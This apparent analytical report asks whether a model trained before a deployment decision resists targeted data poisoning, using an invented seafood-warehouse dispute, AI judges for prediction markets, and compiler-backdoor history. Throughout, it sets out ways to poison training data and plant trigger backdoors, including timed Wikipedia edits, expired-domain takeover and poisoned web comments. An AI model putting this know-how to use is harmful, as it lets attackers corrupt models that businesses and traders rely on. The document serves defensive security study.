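# Does a training cutoff before the deployment decision protect a model against targeted poisoning?

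## What is data poisoning, and what does a training cutoff fix?

Data poisoning means altering a model's training data to change how the model behaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers fooled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Language models have made the problem larger, because their developers train them on trillions of words, mostly from the web, and anyone can add text to much of the web.

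A training cutoff is the date after which the developer says it collected no new training data. One proposed safeguard against poisoning is to choose, for a sensitive job, a model whose cutoff came before anybody decided on the job. The reasoning is that nobody can have doctored the data to sway a decision that did not yet exist. How well this protects against poisoning depends on what the cutoff date fixes in place.

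### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to predict text. According to OpenAI's public explainer, *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, a model early in training fills in the next word of a sentence more or less at random. Training adjusts the weights slightly, over and over, across millions of sentences, until the guesses are good. The finished model keeps no copies of those sentences, so a buyer who worries about one bad document cannot look for it in the model.

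*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) divides the training of a language model into two stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the larger stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across huge, mostly unchecked collections of web text. This gives it general abilities but leaves it awkward to use. Post-training turns it into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. In one common method, people write ideal answers and the model learns to imitate them. In another, people compare answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer.

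A current model's training data comes from many kinds of sources. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Some came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and some from OpenAI's own crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves them. OpenAI also used private datasets from other firms, material it commissioned from experienced professionals, and synthetic text from its earlier models. Conversations in products such as ChatGPT may also be included, unless the user has opted out.

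Once post-training ends, the developer normally freezes the weights, so they no longer change. This keeps new poison out of the weights but doesn't remove any that is already there. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that each Claude model ID refers to one fixed set of weights and that an update ships under a new ID. The software around the weights, such as the safety classifiers, can still change, which can shift behaviour slightly. Release doesn't guarantee that a model is frozen, however. The European Commission's *General FAQ* tells providers to update their public summaries if they train a released model on additional data, so the Commission evidently expects some of them to do it.

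### Where outsiders can write

Pretraining is the stage of training that strangers can influence. As Zhang and colleagues point out, they can edit Wikipedia, post on Reddit or put whatever they like on their own websites, and a developer may later collect all of it.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied one such route, the comment box under a web page, and estimated how likely a stranger's comment is to end up in training data. Of 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive, 3.4% had comments. The team replaced real comments with poisoned ones in its saved copies, without posting anything on live sites, and 71.9% of the poisoned comments survived the pages' conversion to plain text. Only 5.5% of the remaining pages then passed the filters that developers use to remove junk, pages in the wrong language and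 poor writing. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that about 0.13% of crawled pages would carry a poisoned comment into the training data.

For comparison, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training collection whose filters the team used. The attacker may not need many pages either. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of several sizes. The 0.13% is an estimate for one open set of filters, and a commercial developer's filters could let through more or less. The attacker also can't choose which pages a crawler visits, so he has to post in bulk. Graf and colleagues found that online advertisements do not work for text poisoning, because the wording of the ad does not appear in the plain text that crawlers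 extract.

Post-training data is harder for an attacker to reach. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that attacks on the later stages assume the attacker has access to some part of the developer's pipeline, which an ordinary web user lacks. Zhang and colleagues add that developers often check this data by hand. But Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather it from external contractors, and an attacker could become one, though they say the feasibility of this is less well studied. Vassilev and colleagues make a similar point about example answers and human ratings, which developers may deliberately collect from many people.

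### Poisoning with a trigger and without one

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data. It is easy to confuse with two other attacks. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the weights or the training process itself. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a finished model will later process. A cutoff date does not affect prompt injection, because that attack happens after training.

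A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a certain condition, called the trigger, holds. The trigger is often a piece of text in the input. Suppose a company uses a model to screen invoices, and an attacker has poisoned the training data so that the model approves any invoice containing one odd phrase and treats all others normally. The company can test the model on ten thousand ordinary invoices and find nothing wrong, which is why Souly and colleagues warn that the usual evaluations can miss backdoors. Getting the phrase in front of the model is easy, because suppliers write their own invoices.

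Other poisoning needs no trigger. For example, a maker of water pumps might fill repair forums with invented stories about how long its pumps last, so that models learn to recommend them. If this works, everyone who asks about pumps gets a biased answer, and the manufacturer doesn't have to do anything more. Zhang and colleagues call this belief manipulation, and tested it with product comparisons and false facts. They also tested three backdoors, which made a model produce gibberish, repeat a private prompt or comply with harmful requests. Testers can find this kind of bias without knowing a trigger, but only if they think to ask about pumps.

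The distinction between the two is less clear when the trigger already appears in ordinary inputs. For example, a backdoor's trigger could be a company's name, in which case the attacker doesn't need to add anything to the input.

Targeted poisoning can take either form. Vassilev and colleagues use the term for attacks that change a model's output on a small number of chosen inputs. This report uses it for poisoning meant to change a model's behaviour in one particular use, such as one dispute or one customer's system, because that definition is more useful for a question about timing. The invoice backdoor counts as targeted if the attacker had that company in mind. A run of false stories about one party to a lawsuit would also count.

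### One dispute and seven dates

In an invented case, Alder imports frozen seafood and keeps it in a cold store run by Bexley. A power cut ruins a shipment worth €3 million. Bexley says the contract excuses it for events beyond its control, and Alder replies that a cold store ought to have a working generator. The companies agree to submit written arguments to a language model and accept its ruling.

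Seven dates bear on whether somebody could have poisoned the model that they choose.

| Event | In the invented case | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Someone writes a text | A warehouse manager comments on power cuts under a trade magazine's article | March 2023 |
| A crawler collects it | The crawler saves the page, comment included | November 2024 |
| Pretraining data closes | The developer stops adding web text and publishes this month as the training cutoff | January 2025 |
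| Post-training ends | The developer freezes the weights and releases the model | June 2025 |
| The use becomes foreseeable | Alder and Bexley sign a contract that sends disputes to an AI model, without naming one | February 2026 |
| The parties decide on the use (the decision date) | After the power cut, they pick this model | October 2026 |
| The use begins | The model processes both sides' arguments and produces a ruling | November 2026 |

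The date on a web page is poor evidence of when its text was written. An article from 2015 might have a comment from 2023 under it, and an attacker can edit an old page the day before a crawler arrives. The collection date is the one that matters for security, because text must be written before a crawler can save it.

A published knowledge cutoff can be earlier than the end of data collection. OpenAI's product page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. In the public summary for the same model, OpenAI reports that its crawling ran until about May 2026, that it collected some of the data as late as 6 August, and that the model went on sale in the European Union on 3 September. A customer who took the April date as the end of data collection would be off by more than three months.

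Anthropic's *Choosing a model* defines the "training data cutoff" as the end of the period that the training data covers, and the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the two were July 2025 and January 2025, but for a later model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for both, with a release on 1 September. The reliable knowledge cutoff helps users judge whether a model is likely to know about a recent event. For poisoning, the training data cutoff is the relevant date, because text from after the reliable knowledge cutoff can still have shaped the weights, even if the training data includes less from that period.

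In the table, the published cutoff of January 2025 is five months before the end of post-training. Publishing that date isn't dishonest, but Alder and Bexley would be mistaken to assume that an outsider's words couldn't have reached the model after January.

The parties decide to use the model in October 2026, but anyone who saw the contract in February knew that a model might one day rule between these two companies. Well before February, someone who knew nothing of Alder or Bexley could have guessed that some businesses would use language models to settle contract disputes. The gap between the decision and first use is harmless as long as the weights stay frozen. If the developer trains the model further in October and the parties use the newer version, the model that rules in November will have been trained on data from after the decision.

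### What the attacker knows about the use

Security researchers usually sort attackers by what they know about the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe a range from full knowledge, including the weights, to almost none. The attacker in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues is near the bottom of that range, because he does not know the model's design and has no control over post-training. An argument about cutoffs depends instead on what the attacker knew about how the model would be used while he could still add to the training data.

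An informed attacker knows what the model will be used for, as Bexley's managers do by October 2026. If they could still add text to the training data, they would write about Bexley by name, or about exactly this sort of contract clause and power cut. But by the dates in the table they are more than a year too late, which is the main argument for an early cutoff.

A guessing attacker does not know of the dispute but expects one like it. In 2023, an association of warehouse owners might predict that models will soon interpret storage contracts, and publish hundreds of articles and comments claiming that a power cut always excuses the warehouse. Bexley would benefit three years later without doing anything. The articles count as poisoning because of the association's intent. If it had written them only to persuade human lawyers, they would be ordinary advocacy, even though their effect on the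 weights would be the same.

An indifferent attacker does not care how the model will be used. He plants a generic backdoor, such as a trigger that makes the model side with whoever supplies it. If Bexley learns the trigger in October 2026, from the attacker or from someone who bought it, Bexley can put it in its own written argument. The age of the poison makes no difference as long as the backdoor still works.

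Alder and Bexley can confirm that the January 2025 training cutoff came before the October 2026 deployment decision. They also need to know whether outsiders could still influence the model after the cutoff, and how much poisoned data could have been added before it by an attacker who guessed at the deployment or didn't care where the model was deployed.

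## Why would an earlier cutoff make a model harder to target?

In January 2025 nobody could have written a word about Alder's ruined seafood, because the power cut was still more than a year away. If the model's training data closed that month, nobody can have doctored it for the sake of this dispute. The general argument has three premises:

1. To aim poison at a particular use, an attacker has to know about that use when he writes the poison.
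2. Nobody knew about this use before the training cutoff.
3. No text from after the cutoff reached the model.

If all of these are true, nobody targeted this use with poison, because any poison in the model dates from before the cutoff, when no one knew enough about the use to target it.

The argument is attractive because the buyer only has to compare the training cutoff with the date of the deployment decision, without finding the poison. It also applies regardless of the attacker's skill or budget. Even a government with a thousand writers could not have planted text taking Bexley's side in a dispute that hadn't happened yet.

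Alder and Bexley also want a ruling that poisoning hasn't influenced. To conclude that they have one, they must further assume that poisoning can't harm them unless someone targeted them with it.

Every part of this reasoning can be challenged. If a developer keeps adding data after its published cutoff, later text does reach the model. Influence campaigns that run for years cast doubt on the idea that an attacker must know the use to aim at it. Someone who spends a decade promoting one country's claim to an island helps that country in any later ruling about the island, even if he has never heard of AI judges. A generic backdoor can decide the case even when all three numbered premises hold, which undermines the assumption that unaimed poison is harmless. A latent bias, meaning a lean in the model's judgments that ordinary tests miss, undermines it too. And the premise that nobody knew about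 the use before the cutoff fails if somebody anticipated it.

### Naming the judge before the betting starts

People have proposed using the timing argument in prediction markets, where traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens. Somebody then has to decide whether it happened, which can be hard. Traders had put more than $6 million into contracts on the result of Venezuela's presidential election, for example, when the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner and the opposition alleged fraud.

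Polymarket, a large prediction market, sends contested cases to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA, with votes weighted by holdings. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* cites a count in which nine accounts control nearly half of the voting power. Voters may also have bets on the outcome. According to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation found at least one voter with a financial stake in roughly a fifth of disputes.

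In *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* (January 2026), Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, proposed using a language model as the judge instead. Whoever creates a contract should name an exact model version and prompt, he suggests, and record both on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can change without others noticing. Traders could inspect the model, the prompt and the permitted information sources before they bet. When the contract was due to be settled, the named model would run with the recorded prompt, and its answer would determine who gets paid.

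Hall's case for the security of this scheme rests on the model's weights already being fixed when the contract begins. An attacker therefore has to corrupt the sources the model consults or poison its training data. Hall argues that poisoning "requires acting far in advance of the contract, with uncertain payoffs" and at significant cost, which makes it much harder than bribing a committee member.

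Hall's essay offers no experiment or cost estimate to support this argument. It appeared on the site of a16z crypto, part of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, with a note that the views are not the firm's. Hall works with the firm's research lab and advises technology companies. The firm also has a financial interest in the idea. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* reports that it has backed Gensyn, whose platform uses AI models to settle bets.

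The sums in dispute are large enough to attract attackers. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, counted 558 disputes among 140,582 Polymarket events up to October 2025, with a combined trading volume of about $972 million. The pace has since picked up. The Defiant reports more than 1,150 disputed Polymarket markets in 2026 by early June, and Gensyn puts the value of contracts settled by UMA votes in April alone at roughly $1 billion. The outcome of one market on a peace deal with Iran, covered in Dina's (2026) *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, depended on the meaning of the word "permanent". Trading volume overstates what an attacker could win, because it counts a share again each time it is resold, but even a small fraction of $345 million would pay for a lot of poisoned training data.

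A model could plausibly do this job. Wen and colleagues gave five models web search, told them to use only information from before each UMA vote, and compared their answers with the result. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the voters most often, in 232 of 259 disputes, or about 90%. We can't infer from this how often it was right, because critics dispute whether the voters are fair.

In practice, it can be hard to verify that nothing entered the model after the cutoff. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* points out that the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, because the order of calculations on the chips varies slightly between runs. A losing trader who re-runs the prompt and gets the opposite answer can't tell whether this is ordinary variation or whether someone used a newer model than the one on the ledger, so he can't be sure about the cutoff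 either.

### What the order of events can prove

Gensyn has a formal version of the timing argument. In its design, a model gives the first answer, which is wrong with probability *ε*, and token holders can overturn it with a share *α* of the votes. An attacker who wants a false result needs *α* of the votes to overturn a correct answer, but only 1 − *α* to block the correction of a wrong one.

Gensyn measures vulnerability by taking each of these situations, multiplying its probability by how easy the attack is, and keeping the larger result:

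*δ* = max{(1 − *ε*)(1 − *α*), *εα*}

If people with money on the outcome can influence the model's answer, the designer has to plan for the worst value of *ε*, the probability that the model is wrong, and no threshold brings the vulnerability below 1/2. If they can't influence it, *ε* is fixed. The best threshold for overturning the model's answer is then a majority of *α* = 1 − *ε*, which gives a vulnerability of *ε*(1 − *ε*). For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the best threshold is a 95% majority, and the vulnerability falls to 4.75%.

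The gain depends on the model's answer being independent of who has bet what. Gensyn approximates this by fixing the weights and the prompt before the market opens. The bets then can't change the weights, but someone who already knows how the model errs can still choose his bets to match. Gensyn accepts a version of this point, acknowledging that language models make mistakes in patterns that outsiders can learn, which makes it cheap to attack a market with a plan prepared beforehand. A poisoner is in an even better position than such an outsider, because he has tried to create the pattern himself.

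Hall's open design also lowers the poisoner's risk. Once the contract names the model and the prompt, the poisoner can run them on made-up versions of the case to see whether the poison worked. If it didn't, he places no bet and loses only what he spent on the poison. The payoff is uncertain when he writes the poison, as Hall says, but it may be much less uncertain by the time he has to bet.

### An older compiler as a check on a newer one

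Software security has an older version of the timing argument, about compilers, the programs that translate human-written source code into the machine code computers run. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, gave a lecture explaining how to hide a backdoor in a compiler. *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (Cox, 2023) dates the lecture to October 1983.

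In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) describes how he changed a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added code to accept a password of his as well as the real one. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he made a second change that inserted both changes whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself. After building the compiler once in this way, he could delete both changes from the source. Every later compiler built with it from the clean source would still contain the backdoor.

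Someone eventually caught Thompson's test version because a bug made the compiler grow slightly each time it compiled itself. David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist who wrote his doctoral dissertation on the attack, had repeated the long-held belief that nobody ever caught it, and later corrected this in *Dissertation Errata for "Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling"*. Wheeler says a more careful attacker would have avoided the bug.

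Similarly, someone who buys a language model could read every line of the developer's training code and learn nothing about a backdoor that was introduced through the training data.

Wheeler's remedy, described in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), uses a second compiler that he has some reason to trust. He first uses it to compile the suspect compiler's source code. The result should behave just like the suspect, though its machine code will look different because another compiler produced it. He then uses this result to compile the same source again. Since it behaves like the suspect, it should now produce exactly what the suspect produces when it compiles itself. If the output matches the suspect bit for bit, the suspect contains nothing that isn't in its source. In his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009),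 Wheeler tested the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one with a deliberate backdoor, which the check exposed.

The check fails if the second compiler has a matching backdoor. Wheeler argues that if the second compiler is much older than the suspect and the two share no ancestry, the older one is unlikely to contain triggers for a compiler that didn't exist yet. The case for an early cutoff uses the same reasoning. A newer compiler gives less assurance, because its author could have prepared it for any number of older ones.

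Wheeler's conditions for this advice are harder to meet with language models. He wants proof that the old copy really is old, since an attacker might have tampered with it in the meantime. He recommends protected original disks, comparison between independent copies, and cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if the file changes. A buyer could use a hash of a model's weights from 2025 to check that nobody has altered them since, but would have to rely on the developer's records to learn when the training data was collected.

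He also warns that an older version of the same compiler is a weaker check, because an attacker may have corrupted an ancestor of both versions. Language models also share much of their ancestry, since their developers collect many of the same web pages and OpenAI trains on synthetic text from its own earlier models. If Alder and Bexley pick an older model because they distrust a newer one, both models may have trained on the same poisoned page.

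An old backdoor could still affect a new compiler if someone wrote the new compiler's source to trigger it. Wheeler considers this possible in theory. The attacker would need to control the new source, know the old trigger, and have a backdoor whose effect was still relevant. With an AI judge, both companies already have control over the input because they write their own arguments.

The biggest difference is that Wheeler never relies on the old compiler alone. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* explains that using the trusted compiler for everything would mean trusting one program completely again, which was the original problem. Alder and Bexley plan to rely on their model in just this way. Kota (2026) makes a similar point about AI judges in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*,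 arguing that a single model's failings all carry over into its judgments and that it has no means of correcting them. The companies also couldn't copy Wheeler's exact comparison, because two sound models may disagree about whether a power cut excuses a warehouse.

I think Wheeler's work supports the claim that an old program is unlikely to contain an attack on something newer, but it doesn't justify trusting the old program by itself.

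### What a guess is worth

Wheeler also mentions that the defender has the advantage of choosing the checking compilers after the attacker has acted, so the attacker would have to corrupt every compiler the defender might choose. Alder and Bexley have the same advantage if they pick their judge from models that already exist, because anyone who wanted to poison it would have had to guess which model they would choose.

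The value of such a guess is easy to work out with invented numbers. Suppose a contract is worth $1 million to the attacker. There is a 5% chance that the parties choose the model he has poisoned, and a 20% chance that the poison then turns a losing case into a winning one. His expected gain is

$1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 = $10,000.

If the attacker had known which model would be chosen while he could still poison it, his expected gain would have been $200,000. Not knowing reduces that by 95%, to $10,000. A campaign that costs $50,000 would therefore be profitable if he knew the choice but lose money if he didn't, which illustrates Hall's point about uncertain payoffs.

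The result changes if the same poison works in many contracts. For instance, a false rule about power cuts might help warehouses in 200 disputes of the same size.

| What the attacker expects | Chance that the parties choose his model | Contracts | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dispute, model unknown | 5% | 1 | $10,000 |
| One dispute, model known | 100% | 1 | $200,000 |
| Many disputes, model unknown | 5% | 200 | $2 million |
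| Many disputes, one model a common default | 50% | 200 | $20 million |

The $2 million is an average, and the actual outcomes could vary widely. If all 200 contracts use the same model, and the poison works either in all of them or in none, the attacker has a 1% chance of $200 million and a 99% chance of nothing. Most businesses would decline that gamble, but a rich speculator might take it, and so might a government that cares about the rulings for reasons other than money.

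The 5% figure suits an attacker who has bribed a contractor at one developer and can reach only that developer's models. It may be too low for an attacker who posts on the open web, because several developers may collect the same page, giving the attacker a chance to poison many models at once. But developers' filters differ, and poison that works in one model may do nothing in another.

The table also omits the attacker's costs. In a prediction market, the attacker must buy shares as well as write poisoned text. Hall expects traders to study how a model rules and bet accordingly, so the share price may already reflect the model's habits. A poisoner therefore profits most from a bias that nobody else has noticed.

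The attacker also has cheaper options that an early cutoff would not block. Gensyn describes a market on the temperature in Paris in April 2026 that depended on a single airport sensor. The sensor's readings differed from those of every other weather source in the city, and one trader won over $21,000. The authorities are investigating whether somebody tampered with the sensor, perhaps with something like a hairdryer. If the trader was responsible, he made twice the expected gain from poisoning a model for a single $1 million contract, without waiting years for the money.

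### When did the use become foreseeable?

An attacker can start work as soon as he expects a deployment decision, so a cutoff before the decision date may not be early enough. Suppose Alder and Bexley had chosen a model with a cutoff in June 2026. It would have passed the test by four months, since they made their decision in October. But anybody who had seen their February contract would have had four months before the cutoff to write poisoned text. The buyer should therefore compare the cutoff with the date when the use became foreseeable.

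A published proposal can make a use foreseeable to anyone who reads it. Hall wrote in a January 2026 essay that language models might soon settle prediction markets, and outlets such as Bankless and ForkLog, in *AI Can Democratise Prediction Markets*, covered the idea. If somebody creates a market in December 2026 and names Claude Fable 5.1 as the judge, the model's June cutoff will precede the contract by six months, but a reader of Hall's essay would still have had months before the cutoff to prepare. That reader may have had longer, because Hall describes the idea as already gaining support in the industry.

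Such a reader knows that models may judge bets, but he doesn't know which bets will end in a dispute, and that seems hard to predict. Wen and colleagues showed four language models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket events, half of which had led to disputes, and asked them to pick out the disputed ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is limited evidence, because the models were from 2025 and saw only the rules and dates. An attacker also doesn't have to pick the exact event. About 69% of the disputes concerned sports, politics or cryptocurrency, and poison that made a model trust official election results too readily, for example, could help him in many political markets.

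Hall's other recommendations make the choice of model easier to guess. If everyone who creates a market picks a different model and prompt, traders can't easily compare contracts, and their money is spread thinly across them. Hall therefore wants the industry to experiment and then settle on a few standard combinations. This would help traders, but it would also raise the 5% in the attacker's calculation and let him reuse the same poison in more contracts.

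Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works* explains that the creator of a market selects the judge from a limited set of available models, and gives GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6 as examples of those that run in the cloud. If creators chose evenly among just three models, an attacker would have a one-in-three chance of guessing the judge, and his expected gain from a single $1 million contract would rise from $10,000 to about $67,000. He is too late to poison the three named models, which are already finished. But a platform that has used one developer's models for two years will probably use that developer's next model too, and he may still have time to poison that one.

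The defender can reply that guessing how the model will be used still costs money and can fail. The attacker pays for the writing and posting at the start. The developer's filters may then remove his text, later training may weaken its effect, the parties may choose another model, or the dispute may never arise. The time between when he has to begin and the end of data collection is called the poison's earliness. The longer it is, the less he can know about how the model will be used.

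The strength of this reply depends on how much a poisoning campaign costs. If it costs $50,000, the situation in the first row of the table gives good protection. But in experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant one kind of backdoor, and a language model can write that many for very little money. If getting them into the training data is also cheap, an expected payoff of $10,000 might justify the attack, and $2 million certainly would.

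The premise that nobody knew about the use before the cutoff is therefore too strong for most real cases. It is easier to defend the weaker premise that nobody expected the use with enough confidence to make poisoning worthwhile. Protection is then a matter of degree. Alder and Bexley's actual cutoff of January 2025 was thirteen months before their contract, which protects them well against anyone who learned of their plans by reading the contract. It protects them less against a warehouse association that guessed in 2023 that language models would one day interpret storage contracts, and that could benefit from the same poisoning in 200 future disputes.

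## Can poisoned data still enter after the stated cutoff?

Alder and Bexley chose a model with a published training cutoff of January 2025. The timing argument assumes that no later text reached the model. The companies can't check this directly because they have never seen the training data, and later text can get in even if the developer published the date in good faith. It may enter before the developer freezes the weights in June 2025, or long afterwards, when an attacker could know about the dispute.

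### Old copies in new crawls

Researchers can estimate how recent a model's data is without seeing the data. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) calls this estimate an effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that the model predicts best. It can differ from the developer's stated date, and one model can have different effective cutoffs for Wikipedia, newspapers and tax law.

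The method uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the *N* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on the opening of every version. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the text better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. They averaged the results for each month, leaving out extreme values, and took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff, because a model usually predicts a text best if it has trained on it. In the New York Times data, new articles are added instead of old ones being revised, so the team looked for the month when perplexity began to rise.

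For three families of models trained on the Pile, an open dataset, the method gave a date of March 2020, which matches the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. For newer models, the results matched the stated dates less closely. RedPajama's training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model best predicted Wikipedia as it stood in mid-2019.

The team searched the training data and found that new crawls contain a lot of old text. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software misses many. One dataset kept two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their reference numbers, and RedPajama's data held ten identical copies of the article on Adam Sandler. The RefinedWeb dataset excludes Wikipedia's own site but still contains Wikipedia articles, because other sites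 copy them.

An early effective cutoff is no evidence that later text stayed out of the training data. A model with an effective cutoff of 2019 could still have trained on text poisoned in 2022. RedPajama's data, for example, included the 2023 copy of Wikipedia, along with any poison in it. The effective cutoff is an average over thousands of articles, while an attacker may need only a few hundred documents to plant a backdoor. A late campaign to change a model's opinions through volume would have to compete with years of older text, though Cheng and colleagues didn't test this.

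Old copies also help attackers who acted before the cutoff. Suppose the warehouse association slipped a false rule about power cuts into a Wikipedia article in 2023, and an editor removed it a week later. If another site copied the article during that week, crawlers could keep collecting the false version for years. That version could then reach a model even if its developer took only clean copies from Wikipedia itself. The text predates the cutoff, so this doesn't violate it, but deleting poison at its source may not get rid of it.

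### Text from after the stated date

A stated cutoff that is too early weakens the timing argument more than one that is too late. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a model's actual knowledge cutoff can be up to a few months later than the stated one. The paper is about tests in which researchers ask models to predict events that have already happened, which a model can pass if it trained on news of those events. It notes that developers publish the cutoff date to warn users about unreliable answers, not to guarantee that the training data contains nothing later.

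A buyer can't reliably find out when a model's training data ended by asking the model. Some models state a cutoff that is too early and then invent events from long after it, according to *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for estimating cutoffs. Quizzing a model on recent events can mislead too. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. For one group of places that the reform absorbed into others, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer at least 89% of the time when the prompt had no date. Yet most of the models that have information about the reform would seem outdated unless the question mentioned it. A buyer who didn't mention it would think the training data ended earlier than it did.

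Some researchers have tried to build models with a true cutoff. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes a series of models trained only on text that was available at each date, so that a test on old financial data can't benefit from hindsight. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) applies the same rule to post-training. For any text *r*, let *t*ᵖʳᵉ be 1 if the text is in the pretraining data and 0 if it isn't, and let *t*ⁱᶠᵗ be the same for the example conversations used in post-training. Whether the model has seen the text is then

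*t* = max{*t*ᵖʳᵉ, *t*ⁱᶠᵗ},

so a leak into either set is enough. For pretraining, the researchers required a verifiable publication date on every document. For the conversations, they screened for information that would have been unavailable or irrelevant before the year 2000. This screening suits finance researchers, who only need to keep out knowledge of the future. It wouldn't stop a poisoner, who could write a conversation today about nineteenth-century contract law.

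Even genuinely old text can contain words added later. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produced the phrase "Digitized by Google".

### Buying the address behind an old link

A dataset's release date can mislead a buyer in much the same way. Some publishers can't distribute their data because of cost, privacy or copyright, so they publish a list of links and leave each developer to download the content. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how an attacker can exploit the delay between publication and download. When the owner of a web address on the list stops paying for it and it expires, an attacker can buy it and put his own content there. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's version. The paper calls this split-view poisoning,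 because the publisher and the developer see different content at the same link.

Carlini and colleagues studied ten image datasets, most of them with captions. An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any one of them for less than $60 a year. Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of the web addresses they list have expired. The table gives some of the study's figures.

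| Dataset | Released | Share of data at expired addresses | Downloads per month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 15 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 3 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 7 |

The team bought a few addresses from each list and counted more than 800 downloads it could have poisoned, though it returned only error messages. New lists aren't safe either. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it came out, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its images. In a private test, the team replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's roughly 400 million images and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

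A dataset published in 2021 as a list of web addresses can therefore contain content from 2026. Buyers should ask when the developer downloaded the data rather than when the list was published. The problem is smaller for ordinary web text because Common Crawl distributes saved copies of pages. Carlini and colleagues searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack, and found none. The one suspicious address belonged to a speculator who used it to show advertisements.

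They propose publishing a cryptographic hash of every item with the list, so that developers can discard anything that has changed. Six of the datasets now come with hashes, and the team added hash checking as an option in the most popular download program. But three datasets released in 2023, after the warning, had no hashes, and most download scripts for two older face datasets did not check the available hashes.

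Strict hash checking also discards harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in the original CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. A developer who required a match would have to discard the other 1.8 million, even though websites often resize or re-encode images for innocent reasons. And if a page was already poisoned when the publisher listed it, the hash will still match.

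### A Wikipedia edit just before the snapshot

An attacker can poison training data through Wikipedia even though its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. Developers train on periodic snapshots instead of the live site, and a bad edit that is online when its article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. English Wikipedia makes its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. It copies the articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would copy a given article to within about 30 minutes. To allow for error in their measurements, they assumed that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour on average. About 32% of the corrections in Wikipedia's history took more than an hour.

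The team calculated from these figures that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a single snapshot. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets because their snapshots take less time and are more predictable.

The researchers made no edits themselves, and they say that blocks and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. For an attacker targeting one article, such as the one on contract clauses about events beyond a company's control, the figure is more useful as a rough chance of success per attempt. That chance is low, about one in fifteen, but each attempt takes almost no effort.

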